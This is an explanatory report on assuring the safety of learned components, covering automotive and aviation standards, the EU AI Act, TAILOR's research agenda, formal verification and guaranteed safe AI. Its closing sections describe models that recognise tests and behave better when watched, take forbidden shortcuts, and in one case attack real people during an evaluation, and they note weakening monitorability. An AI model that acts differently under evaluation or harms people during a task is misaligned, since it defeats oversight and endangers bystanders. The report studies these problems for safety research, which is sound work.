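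ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI components and adds steps for their development. Engineers derive safety requirements for the component and its data, then use the resulting evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also plan how to monitor the component in operation and reassess it after a change. For SMIRK, engineers could have required the data to include pedestrians in high-visibility clothing and separately limited how many of them the system misses. ISO 26262 alone would not have led them to that data requirement, because nothing had malfunctioned when the system rejected the construction worker.

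Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, first published UL 4600 in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The standard requires a safety case and lists subjects that the case must address, including training data, sensor failures, other road users, maintenance and changes after release. Developers can leave out many of the listed items, but they must explain why. An independent assessor then examines the case. The standard sets no minimum number of test miles and no maximum crash rate.

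Developers must also choose safety performance indicators, measurements that reveal when a claim in the safety case is false. For the claim that a car stops for school buses, one indicator could be the number of times a car passes a stopped bus. A single incident would require the developer to reconsider its argument, even if nobody was hurt and the overall crash rate remained low. The standard's weakness is that a developer can write a well-organised case around poor evidence, so its effectiveness depends heavily on the assessor.

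### General standards and the process industry

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI across industries, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure the first class with existing safety standards. For the second, they can use other methods to make up for what those standards lack. For the third, no adequate set of methods is known. A small network with a few sensor inputs might belong in the second class if a proof can compensate for the missing traceability. The report also distinguishes between AI that makes decisions in a safety function, AI that only helps engineers develop one, and AI that has no influence on the safety function.

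A technical report gives guidance but no binding requirements. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the successor as an early-stage project in April 2024.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods to assess a network's robustness. It gives engineers a method for producing evidence, but they still have to decide which property matters and how much change the network must tolerate. A guide from the Spanish AI agency, AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), describes several such properties:

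- **Stability** limits how much the output may change when the input varies within a given range.
- **Sensitivity** measures how strongly the output responds. For an insulin pump, the dose must stay within the manufacturer's limits whatever the variation in the input.
- **Relevance** measures which inputs influence the output, so that a person can check whether the system relies on the right ones.
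- **Reachability** concerns a system acting over several steps, and whether it can reach a goal or a state it must avoid.

To test the sensitivity of a program that detects false police reports, the guide suggests randomly changing 5% of the words in each report.

Some industries have no established route for certifying a learned safety function. IEC 61511 covers the systems that bring a chemical plant or other process facility to a safe state, for example when the pressure gets too high. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, compares the standard with the networks that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is exploring for its accelerators and industrial equipment. It finds that the standard does not consider neural networks for safety functions. An engineer could still let a network run the process and leave the emergency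 shutdown to conventional equipment as a trusted backup.

Fink and colleagues draw on the newer standards to describe how three specialists can specify such a network. A safety engineer identifies the hazard, a control engineer translates it into a limit such as "the temperature never exceeds 60°C", and a formal methods expert turns the limit into a query for a verifier. They often have to repeat these steps because their fields use different terms.

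The query given to a verifier can be quite different from the original question. For a cooling tower at CERN, engineers wanted to know whether the network could ever select a fan speed in a certain range. A verifier proves statements about all inputs, so they used it to try to prove that the network never selects such a speed. A counterexample would be welcome, because it would be an input for which the network does select one.

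### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which providers can achieve with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The law sets no numerical threshold, so deciding whether SMIRK's minimum of 93% of pedestrians detected is sufficient, for example, would require an argument about the intended use.

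Article 15 also allows a system to keep learning in service. Its provider must then control feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data the system later learns from. For instance, a program that recommends employees for promotion might learn from promotions based on its own recommendations.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, an implementation timeline, the new dates are:

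- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as decisions about promotion.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

The lack of standards was one reason for the delay. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has published for this purpose, are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By 21 October 2026 they had completed one, on quality management, and the others were still in development. AESIA identifies the draft prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness.

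Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars or aircraft. Lawmakers must instead incorporate the Act's high-risk requirements into the rules for each of those industries, and EASA's 2025 proposal responds to this duty. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery under the same arrangement, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to add the high-risk requirements to the machinery rules. An engineer working on a pedestrian detector therefore has to consult vehicle regulation as well as the AI Act.

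### How the regimes compare

| Standard or law | Formal verification | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with its formal methods supplement, DO-333 | Allowed in place of some tests | No provision; engineers must verify changed software again |
| EASA learning assurance, 2024 guidance | Allowed as a way to meet some objectives | Not covered; the model is fixed before approval |
| ED-324/ARP6983, draft | Allowed | Not covered |
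| ISO 26262 | Recommended for software at the two highest safety levels | No provision |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Recommended for high-risk systems | Changes require reassessment |
| UL 4600 | Allowed | Allowed if the safety case covers it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Recommended for high-risk systems | No binding rule |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Recommended for high-risk systems, with a method | No binding rule |
| IEC 61511 | No provision for networks | No provision for networks |
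| AI Act, Article 15 | Allowed | Allowed if the provider controls feedback loops |

This section relies on Fink and colleagues' reading of the recommendations in ISO/PAS 8800 and the two ISO/IEC documents. None of these regimes requires a formal proof about a network. Many properties are still beyond what verifiers can check, so requiring a proof would exclude most camera-based systems or encourage developers to prove easy properties that have little to do with the hazard.

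### Certifying the process or the product

Critics object that standards mostly certify how a team worked, and that a careful team can still build an unsafe system. For example, SMIRK's safety case contained everything that AMLAS requires but did not account for the high miss rate for the construction worker. DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software developed at a given level. NASA (2024) identified evidence that is relevant and necessary for assuring learned components in aircraft, but this does not establish how much evidence is enough.

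Defenders of process standards can reply that testing cannot confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours, so authorities need some other basis for a decision. A disciplined process removes many known sources of error, and commercial aircraft with software developed in this way have an excellent safety record. But that record also reflects redundancy, trained pilots and decades of accident investigation, so it does not show how much the software process contributed. Learning assurance has no comparable record yet.

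The newer regimes partly answer the objection to relying on process evidence, because they also require evidence about the product. EASA's process requires engineers to examine the trained network's behaviour, and UL 4600 requires measurements that can show after release that a safety claim is false. These measurements help only if they address the hazard. Process compliance is good evidence that engineers implemented a trained network correctly, because implementation produces conventional code, but it is much weaker evidence that the network learned the right function.

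## What reviews, engineers and research programmes such as TAILOR call for

Before the results exist, funding agencies and standards bodies have to decide which research to fund and which evidence to require, so they rely partly on expert judgement from research agendas, literature reviews, workshops and interviews. These sources can show what informed people think is missing, but not that a particular car is safe. How much weight the opinions deserve depends on who gave them and how they were collected.

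### TAILOR's case for combining learning with reasoning

TAILOR was a network of European research laboratories that the EU funded from 2020 to 2024, with Linköping University in Sweden as coordinator. According to CORDIS, the EU's information service on research results, it had 54 partners in 20 countries, and about 100 other laboratories joined the wider network. TAILOR paid for joint projects and research visits, organised training, and wrote a handbook and a research roadmap.

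In TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*, the partners blame part of the distrust of AI on the massive use of black-box methods that rely only on data. They argue that trustworthy systems need three techniques that separate research communities have developed:

- **Learning** finds patterns in examples, such as what a pedestrian looks like.
- **Optimisation** searches for the best choice under given constraints, such as how hard to brake when another car is following closely.
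- **Reasoning** draws conclusions from stated facts and rules, such as "do not move while a person may be under the car".

Stated rules appeal to safety engineers, who can read a rule, trace it to a hazard and sometimes prove that the system obeys it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes one such combination, for a controller that learns by trial and error. Its shield is a program in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts and rules can have probabilities. The program contains three things: how likely the controller is to choose each action, uncertain facts about the situation, such as an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and rules that define a crash. A neural network can supply the facts. ProbLog then works out how likely each action is to be safe and adjusts the controller's choice:

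new probability of an action = old probability × (chance that this action is safe) / (overall chance of safety under the old probabilities)

Suppose the controller would accelerate with probability 0.6 and brake with probability 0.4. Under one rule, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time, and braking is always safe. With an 80% chance of an obstacle, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The overall chance of safety is 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.568. The new probability of accelerating is therefore 0.6 × 0.28 / 0.568, or about 30%, and the overall chance of safety rises from 57% to 79%.

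This shield only makes accelerating less likely, whereas one that bans every action above a risk limit would have ruled it out. The engineer therefore has to check that the remaining risk is acceptable. The rule also cannot make up for a network that misses the obstacle. If an obstacle is there but the network estimates the probability at 10%, the controller still accelerates 58% of the time. The probability of a crash is then 52%, barely lower than the 54% without any rules.

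### The roadmap for 2022 to 2030

The roadmap's editors began with a questionnaire to the leaders of TAILOR's research and innovation groups, but received too few contributions to build a complete roadmap. They then gathered material at workshops of the scientific groups and at three workshops with industry and public bodies, on the public sector, mobility and healthcare. More than 80 people discussed a draft in February 2022, according to AI-on-Demand Platform's *Contribute to the Roadmap for Trustworthy AI 2020-2030* (2022), and their comments led to several changes. Linköping University (2022) announced the finished roadmap that September. TAILOR's coordinator, Fredrik Heintz, said it was a good idea to show decision-makers and funders how many research problems remain.

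The section on safety states that the technical foundations of traditional safety engineering are inadequate for systems whose learned parts interact with people and the environment with growing autonomy, and even less adequate for systems that keep learning in service. Machine learning researchers have meanwhile focused on performance on particular benchmarks and neglected safety. TAILOR therefore calls for stronger links between machine learning, safety engineering and formal methods. Engineers should verify systems under acceptable assumptions whenever possible, and otherwise measure how often, how badly and in which contexts they fail.

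"Inadequate" is the contributors' judgement. They did not measure which methods fail. The review of automotive software methods cited in the first section found that most of those methods still applied to learned models, so it supports only a narrower claim. Hazard analysis, redundancy and independent monitors still work, and much of the safety argument for a learned component depends on them.

| Area | Short term | Long term |
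|---|---|---|
| Measuring trustworthiness | Methods to measure and evaluate it | Tools that audit systems continuously and correct problems |
| Science | Formalisms that people can interpret, with metrics for safety, robustness and fairness; controllers that combine models with data; benchmarks and wider uses for automated AI | Agents that recognise when to ask for human supervision; a computational theory of mind; safe use of automated AI by non-experts |
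| Innovation | Reusable hybrid systems with benchmarks; explanations suited to different users | "Trust by design", including verification of critical systems |

Automated AI, which here means software that selects and configures AI methods without an expert, is the subject of three of the seven scientific recommendations. It was also the subject of one of TAILOR's four groups on learning, optimisation and reasoning. This emphasis is to be expected when researchers draw up an agenda for their own field. Formal methods are prominent in the diagnosis, but none of the recommendations mentions them by name, and verification appears only in the last long-term recommendation.

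None of the recommendations has a target figure or a date more precise than "short term" or "long term". A measurable recommendation might be to build, by 2030, a verifier that proves a stated property on 90% of test images for a detector as large as SMIRK's, in ten minutes per image. TAILOR left detailed priorities and timing to a second version. In December 2024, AI4Europe's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024) still presented the document as the first version.

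### The handbook's division of the field

TAILOR also wrote an encyclopaedia of terms, because its partners found that researchers lacked common definitions. In the entry on safety, Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Safety and Robustness*, divide the field into seven groups:

1. **Foundations** covers ideas that the other groups share, such as uncertainty and levels of autonomy.
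2. **Specification and modelling** covers how to describe hazards, requirements and the behaviour of the system.
3. **Verification and validation** includes proof, simulation and testing before release.
4. **Runtime monitoring and enforcement** covers checks during operation and the fallback to a safe state.
5. **Human-machine interaction** includes overconfidence and loss of attention, as with the safety driver in the Uber crash.
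6. **Process assurance and certification** covers how a team works, what it records and how an authority approves the result.
7. **Safety-related ethics, security and privacy** includes attacks that push a system into a dangerous state.

The handbook entry adapts the division from a 2019 survey, *Towards an AI safety landscape*, one of whose authors also worked on the handbook, and follows several earlier classifications. The division is useful as a checklist. For instance, a safety case with a robustness proof and a test record has evidence from the third group only.

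The handbook has not ended the confusion over terms. It defines robustness as reliable operation under harsh conditions, including attacks, developer errors and poisoned training data. A verifier's proof of local robustness covers only a tiny part of this definition, so an engineer who reports that a network "is robust" still has to explain what that means.

### What came of the agenda

By its 18th month, TAILOR had produced more than 100 scientific articles, more than 50 of them top-level according to CORDIS. Only a little over 14, about one in seven, had authors from two or more partners. TAILOR set out to reduce the fragmentation of European research, but the pandemic prevented in-person project meetings throughout this period. Publication counts do not measure whether combining learning with reasoning makes systems safer.

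The shield experiments described earlier give some support for the thesis. Explicit reasoning about risk helped in simulation, with a trade-off that depended on how well the system was modelled.

Automated configuration is another test, because verifiers have many settings that an expert would otherwise choose by hand. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) applies the idea to networks with sigmoids, the S-shaped functions that a verifier must enclose between straight lines. If a sigmoid's input lies between −3 and −1, any tangent to the curve in that range is a valid lower line. The tangent at −2 is never more than 0.045 below the curve, while the tangent at −3 is up to 0.13 below it. Poor choices at many neurons can make the final bound too loose to prove anything. Automatic design can tighten such bounds without weakening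 the guarantee, since every candidate line is valid, but it doesn't help with choosing which property to verify.

It is hard to say how much of this progress TAILOR caused. Research on probabilistic shields, for example, has continued with other funding. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) acknowledges grants from KU Leuven, the Flemish government, the European Research Council and a Swedish programme, among others.

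Some of TAILOR's planning work also continued in a joint agenda for Europe's AI networks. TAILOR led the writing with ELISE, another EU network. The first version appeared in September 2023, according to AI-on-Demand Platform's *The Joint Strategic Research Agenda (SRA)* (2023), and the European Commission describes a 2024 version with nine research challenges. A later network, ELIAS, set different priorities. Its *Strategic Research Agenda (SRA) on Pathways to Responsible and Sustainable AI* (2025) has five pillars, none of which is safety engineering: a sustainable planet, a sustainable society, trustworthy AI for individuals, scientific excellence, and entrepreneurship.

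### The National Academies and other programmes

The US National Academies reached a similar diagnosis through a more formal process. A committee heard from researchers, automation experts and safety professionals. Outside reviewers criticised its draft but were not asked to endorse the conclusions. The foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the study. Of the ten members who served to the end, two worked for companies, IBM and Microsoft, and none worked for a maker of cars, aircraft or medical devices.

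The committee considered only physical harm to people, property and the environment, whereas TAILOR's roadmap also covers fairness, privacy and sustainability. It left the role of human operators and cybersecurity to other studies, so its agenda omits much of the fifth and seventh groups in TAILOR's handbook. However, its ten research gaps are more specific. They include tools for specifying training data, methods for detecting when a network relies on an irrelevant cue, general ways to express uncertainty about complex predictions, and verification of larger networks. As an example of an irrelevant cue, the committee describes a network that used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

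The National Academies want benchmarks to divide each dataset into scenarios and assign each scenario a severity of harm. The learned component should keep risk below a limit across a range of possible mixes of scenarios, which would change what developers optimise. Suppose detector A misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 2% in fog, while detector B misses 0.3% in both, and every miss is equally harmful. If a tenth of encounters happen in fog, A misses 0.29% overall and is slightly more accurate than B. If half happen in fog, A misses 1.05% and B still misses 0.3%. If the limit is 0.5% for both mixes, only B passes.

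The committee also judged that, at the end of 2024, verification was orders of magnitude behind the best perception networks, and it named small CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers as difficult cases. In the competitions since then, the leading verifier has improved clearly on CIFAR-100 but hardly at all on TinyImageNet or vision transformers. More importantly, the committee did not expect scaling alone to solve the problem, because a change in the weather is not a small change to each pixel. It suggested learning realistic changes with image generators and verifying the network on those, as some of the runway benchmarks now do.

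ELSA, an EU network on secure and safe AI, argues in *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023) that defining the threat comes first, because properties such as robustness have no clear meaning without it. A standard robustness proof covers an attacker who slightly changes every pixel in the camera's data, but not one who uses a printed sticker to change a few pixels a great deal. Other threats, such as fog, involve no attacker. ELSA's other two challenges are private collaborative learning and human oversight. It also wants researchers to study which goals conflict or are impossible, so that they don't make false promises.

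Other programmes are closer to industry or defence. In France's Confiance.ai programme, companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales worked with research institutes on methods and tools for industrial products. The National Academies credit the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, with a "pivotal role" in verifying systems with learned components. This too is expert opinion, because the committee does not estimate what would have happened without the programme.

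These agendas largely agree that machine learning and safety engineering need closer links. But the groups behind them come from overlapping professions, read much of the same literature and share an interest in more research. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected sources would be.

### A review of 46 studies

A systematic review chooses its sources by stated rules, which makes it harder for authors to pick studies that suit them. For their review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) searched four digital libraries for work published from 2020 to June 2025. They found 916 papers and kept 46 that applied formal methods directly to learned components and reported experiments.

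They found that most of the studies used small or medium-sized networks and narrow benchmarks, with little testing in real conditions. Nearly all applied formal methods only after training, and few discussed how to connect the methods to ordinary machine learning software. The expertise required may also put companies off. Of the 46 papers, seven explicitly discussed their own limitations, six did so in part, and 33 did not, so readers of those 33 have to look for hidden assumptions themselves.

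The search rules also shaped the results. Papers had to contain terms such as "safety-critical" and either "testing" or "traditional verification", and Newcomb and Ochoa removed any that did not mention formal methods or formal verification by name. The search of Springer alone returned 705 papers, so they required one of five terms, such as "formal" or "verification", in the title, which removed 570 papers before anyone had read an abstract.

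As a result, the counts are a poor measure of the size of each research area. Only one of the 46 studies has shielding as its main method, although researchers have published many more papers on shields. The finding that formal methods rarely enter training is also partly due to the search. Certified training has a substantial literature, but its papers often use words such as "certified robustness" instead of the search terms. The finding about small networks is more secure because evidence from the verification competitions and the National Academies also supports it.

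Newcomb and Ochoa also asked how formal methods improve on testing. Their answer draws on 18 studies that briefly describe the limits of testing, such as the fact that no test set can cover infinitely many inputs. The point is correct, but it is an argument made by people who had already chosen formal methods, not a measurement. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to give two teams the same system and budget, have one test it and the other verify it, and compare the dangerous faults each found.

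### Where engineers' needs differ

Much of the evidence about what engineers need comes from interviews and from workshops such as TAILOR's. Both can reveal problems that researchers had overlooked. But the participants are usually volunteers, they may not be free to discuss their employer's failures, and a few companies cannot represent an industry. TAILOR's workshops are also weak as a survey because the roadmap lists participants' ideas on mobility without recording how many people supported each, and because AI researchers helped to organise the discussion and wrote the summary.

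Participants in the mobility workshop asked for standard ways to validate AI components, systems that recognise unfamiliar situations, and human control at any time. These requests fit the research agendas well, as does a request from one of TAILOR's industrial partners for ways to explain and verify AI that works on time series, such as sensor readings.

Other requests concern matters that a new algorithm would not settle:

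- **Shared data.** The mobility participants wanted a large common pool of data to train on and to find errors with. TAILOR's final recommendations do not include one, while the National Academies do ask for public datasets. Companies may be reluctant to contribute, and the participants themselves noted the conflict with protecting sensitive data.
- **Permission to break rules.** An automated car may need to break a traffic rule in an emergency, for example by crossing a solid line to avoid a fallen cyclist. The participants expected this to make certification much harder. Engineers can add the exception to a specification, but someone with authority has to decide when it applies.
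- **Usable targets.** A faster verifier does not help a team that has only broad metrics and no precise property to verify, as in the interviews on automotive perception.
- **Believable simulators.** Neither TAILOR's recommendations nor the National Academies' ten gaps make it a separate goal to build simulators good enough for testing perception, which developers have said they lack.
- **Maintained tools.** TAILOR reports that most software combining learning with reasoning consists of academic prototypes that are not robust enough for industry, and that small companies lack ready-made products. Newcomb and Ochoa likewise call for documented toolkits that work with common machine learning software.

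The last difference may come from incentives. Researchers can publish a new verification method, but they get less credit for making a tool support one more neural network operator or for keeping it working for ten years. An engineer with a deadline may need that work, as the team behind the helicopter weight estimator found.

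## Large general-purpose models

A large language model, such as Claude or GPT, has billions of parameters and no fixed task. People use the same model to write software, summarise medical notes and plan holidays. Methods that treat a component as a black box still apply. Engineers can analyse the hazards of each use, put a conventional guard around the model and write a safety case. They can also estimate the failure rate by testing. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day could fail in 10,000 of them. The bound also holds only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Methods for proving properties of the network directly have not carried over to models of this kind.

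### Why direct proof stops working

A model with 70 billion parameters is about a million times as large as the vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition, which are already hard for the leading verifier. Language models are also transformers, but they have many more layers over which the bounds can loosen. They generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and add it to the input for the next. A 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 runs of the network, each depending on the earlier ones, so the bounds can widen from run to run, as they do in reachability analysis.

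Formal verification would need a precisely stated property even with unlimited computing power, and nobody can write "the answer does no harm" as a condition on tokens. The sentence "bleach and ammonia give off a toxic gas" can protect someone cleaning a bathroom or help someone who wants to poison a neighbour. Engineers can state simpler properties exactly, such as that the model never outputs a certain word, but a text filter can enforce that without any proof about the network.

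Researchers have proved properties of much smaller language components. The sentence classifiers in the competition described by Ladner and colleagues have about 4,000 parameters. One task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The winning tool proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and refuted the rest. The proofs do not cover the separate, much larger language model that turns each sentence into numbers for the classifier.

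In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. They first worked out how the trained network finds the maximum, then used that explanation to avoid checking every input. More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, but small unexplained errors added up and loosened them. The task also had an exact definition of the right answer, which a chatbot's task lacks.

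### Guaranteed safe AI

Engineers can avoid proving anything about the model if they check what it produces. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call a system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
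- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee can be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The closed-loop proofs about taxiing aircraft have the same three parts, with the image generator and the equations of motion as the world model.

Suppose an AI system plans which power stations will run tomorrow evening. According to the world model, demand will be between 38 and 42 gigawatts, and at most one station will fail, with a loss of no more than 1.3 gigawatts. The specification requires supply to meet demand even after such a failure. If the plan provides 44 gigawatts, at least 42.7 remain, so the verifier accepts it. The plan can come from a language model that nobody understands, because the guarantee does not depend on how the plan was produced. But if a cold evening pushes demand to 43 gigawatts,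 a failure could still cause a blackout.

Critics doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough for formal verification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that the threats people worry about most involve processes too complex to model precisely. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, a verifier would need to model what the sequence does in a human body.

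Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model does not have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and the use. Where possible, it should allow for more outcomes than could really occur, as the range of 38 to 42 gigawatts is meant to do. This works for the power stations, because engineers have decades of demand records, but it is much less convincing for a system that talks to people. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to include every future effect relevant to the specification, and for a chatbot those effects include what its readers decide to do.

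The other main objection is that nobody can specify harm. The definition allows for some doubt about this by accepting a set of specifications or a probability distribution over them. A plan that satisfies every specification in a set is safer than a plan that satisfies only one, but it could still cause a harm that none of them covers. Proponents can also choose narrower rules, such as requiring a DNA synthesiser to refuse every sequence that matches a list of known pathogens. Engineers could prove that the synthesiser's software obeys this rule, but the rule would not cover pathogens missing from the list.

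These replies make the proposal plausible for systems with a narrow task and a well-understood environment, but they do not show how to obtain a guarantee for a general-purpose assistant.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build such guarantees in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. ARIA (2024) described the aim as combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs to reach the level of assurance people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Britain's electricity grid was one possible use, since balancing it cost £7 billion in 2022/3.

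In November 2025 the programme cancelled a planned phase of machine learning research. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that the team would probably have selected no applicants, because it now expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon without its help. In its updated programme thesis, ARIA moves the £18 million set aside for that research to tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs. ARIA also now considers timely international agreement on a "gatekeeper" less likely. A gatekeeper would let an AI system's plan take effect only after the plan passed a check like the one on the power stations.

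The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, with cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely first areas. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware correct. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Proofs about software are easier than proofs about the physical world, because programs already have a mathematical meaning and the world model can be much smaller.

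### How AI changes the cost of proof

Proving software correct used to be too expensive for most projects. Verifying the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years, and the team published its result in 2009. Much of that work was writing proof steps for a computer to check.

AI suits formal proof writing because a wrong attempt does little damage. A language model can propose thousands of faulty proofs, and the checker will reject each of them until the model finds a correct one. Engineers have to trust the checker but not the model. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

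Benchmarks of verified software already showed rapid progress in 2025. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, 44% in Verus, which verifies programs in Rust, and 27% in Lean. Over the preceding year, the success rate on the related task of writing only the proofs in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96%. These figures predate the models that produced 2026's mathematical results, so current systems can probably do much better. Most of the programs were also short and self-contained, and the models did not have to write the specifications.

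A larger example is Vibecheck, which came second in the verification competition. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, a coding agent. According to Ladner and colleagues, it uses bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer solving, adjustable slopes for ReLUs and a fast form of branch and bound. Most of these were known techniques, which the agent had to implement correctly and combine. Both researchers also worked on nnenum, an older verifier that came eleventh, although it ran without a GPU and entered only half as many benchmarks. Their experience makes Vibecheck better evidence of what experts can do with an agent than of what a newcomer could do.

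Nobody has proved Vibecheck correct. The evidence that it is sound comes from testing, and it received no penalties in the competition's regular track. The competition also gave Vibecheck's developers an unusually clear target, with exact properties and a program that checks every counterexample.

### Whether the specification is now the scarce resource

If AI can write both the program and its proof, the engineer's main job is to say what the program should do. Suppose a bank specifies a transfer of *n* pounds from account A to account B in two lines:

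- A's new balance is its old balance minus *n*.
- B's new balance is its old balance plus *n*.

An AI system writes a program that subtracts *n* pounds from account A and adds *n* pounds to account B, and proves that the program meets its specification for every integer *n*. The owner of account A then requests a transfer of −100 pounds, so the program adds 100 pounds to A and takes 100 pounds from B. The proof is correct, but the specification should have required *n* to be positive. Even with that condition, the program would let A's owner transfer more money than A contains.

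The same specification has another flaw, which trying to prove the program correct would expose. If A and B are the same account, its balance would have to both fall and rise by *n*, which is impossible unless *n* is zero. The proof would fail, and the engineer would learn that the specification is missing a case. A proof attempt can therefore reveal that no program can satisfy a specification, but not that the specification allows unwanted behavior.

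AI can also help write specifications. On Verina, a 2025 benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, the best model wrote a sound and complete specification for about half the tasks and a successful proof for fewer than 5%. Models have since become far better at proving, and probably better at writing specifications too. But the benchmark could score specifications only because people had already decided what each program should do. In a new project, someone still has to identify the requirements, such as rejecting a transfer of −100 pounds because it would take money from the recipient.

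For conventional software, then, writing the specification is becoming the main difficulty. This claim is weaker for neural networks, because a verifier may still have to consider an exponential number of cases even when proofs are easier to write. Systems that act in the physical world also need measurements to show that the world model is accurate, which easier proofs do not provide.

### When a model recognises a test

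Most uses of a general-purpose model have neither a specification nor a world model, so developers rely heavily on behavioural tests. They give the model a task in which it could cheat, deceive or cause damage, and record what it does. The result applies to real use only if the model would behave the same way outside the test.

Suppose a model never cheats on tasks it recognises as tests but cheats on 30% of other tasks. If it recognises none of ten tests, the chance that it passes them all is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%, so ten passes are strong evidence that a model does not behave this way. If it recognises nine of the ten, the chance rises to 70%, and ten passes are almost no evidence. Additional tests add evidence only when the model does not recognise them.

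Current models often suspect that they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this without being sure of it or acting differently because of it. The 96% is therefore the share of runs in which the results could be misleading, and it doesn't measure how far off they are.

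Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. A system that reads the model's internal values judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

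A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, compared models' behaviour with and without a statement that they were being evaluated. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. When an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on a single task. The line may also have acted as a hint to behave well, and the 34% may be too low if the model sometimes recognised the test without being told.

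When a model recognises that it is being tested, bad behaviour is still informative and deserves much more weight than a pass. During a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

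Developers could rely more on monitoring during use, usually by having a second language model review the first one's actions and written reasoning. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

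Some developers now publish structured arguments that their models are acceptably safe. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is broader and covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

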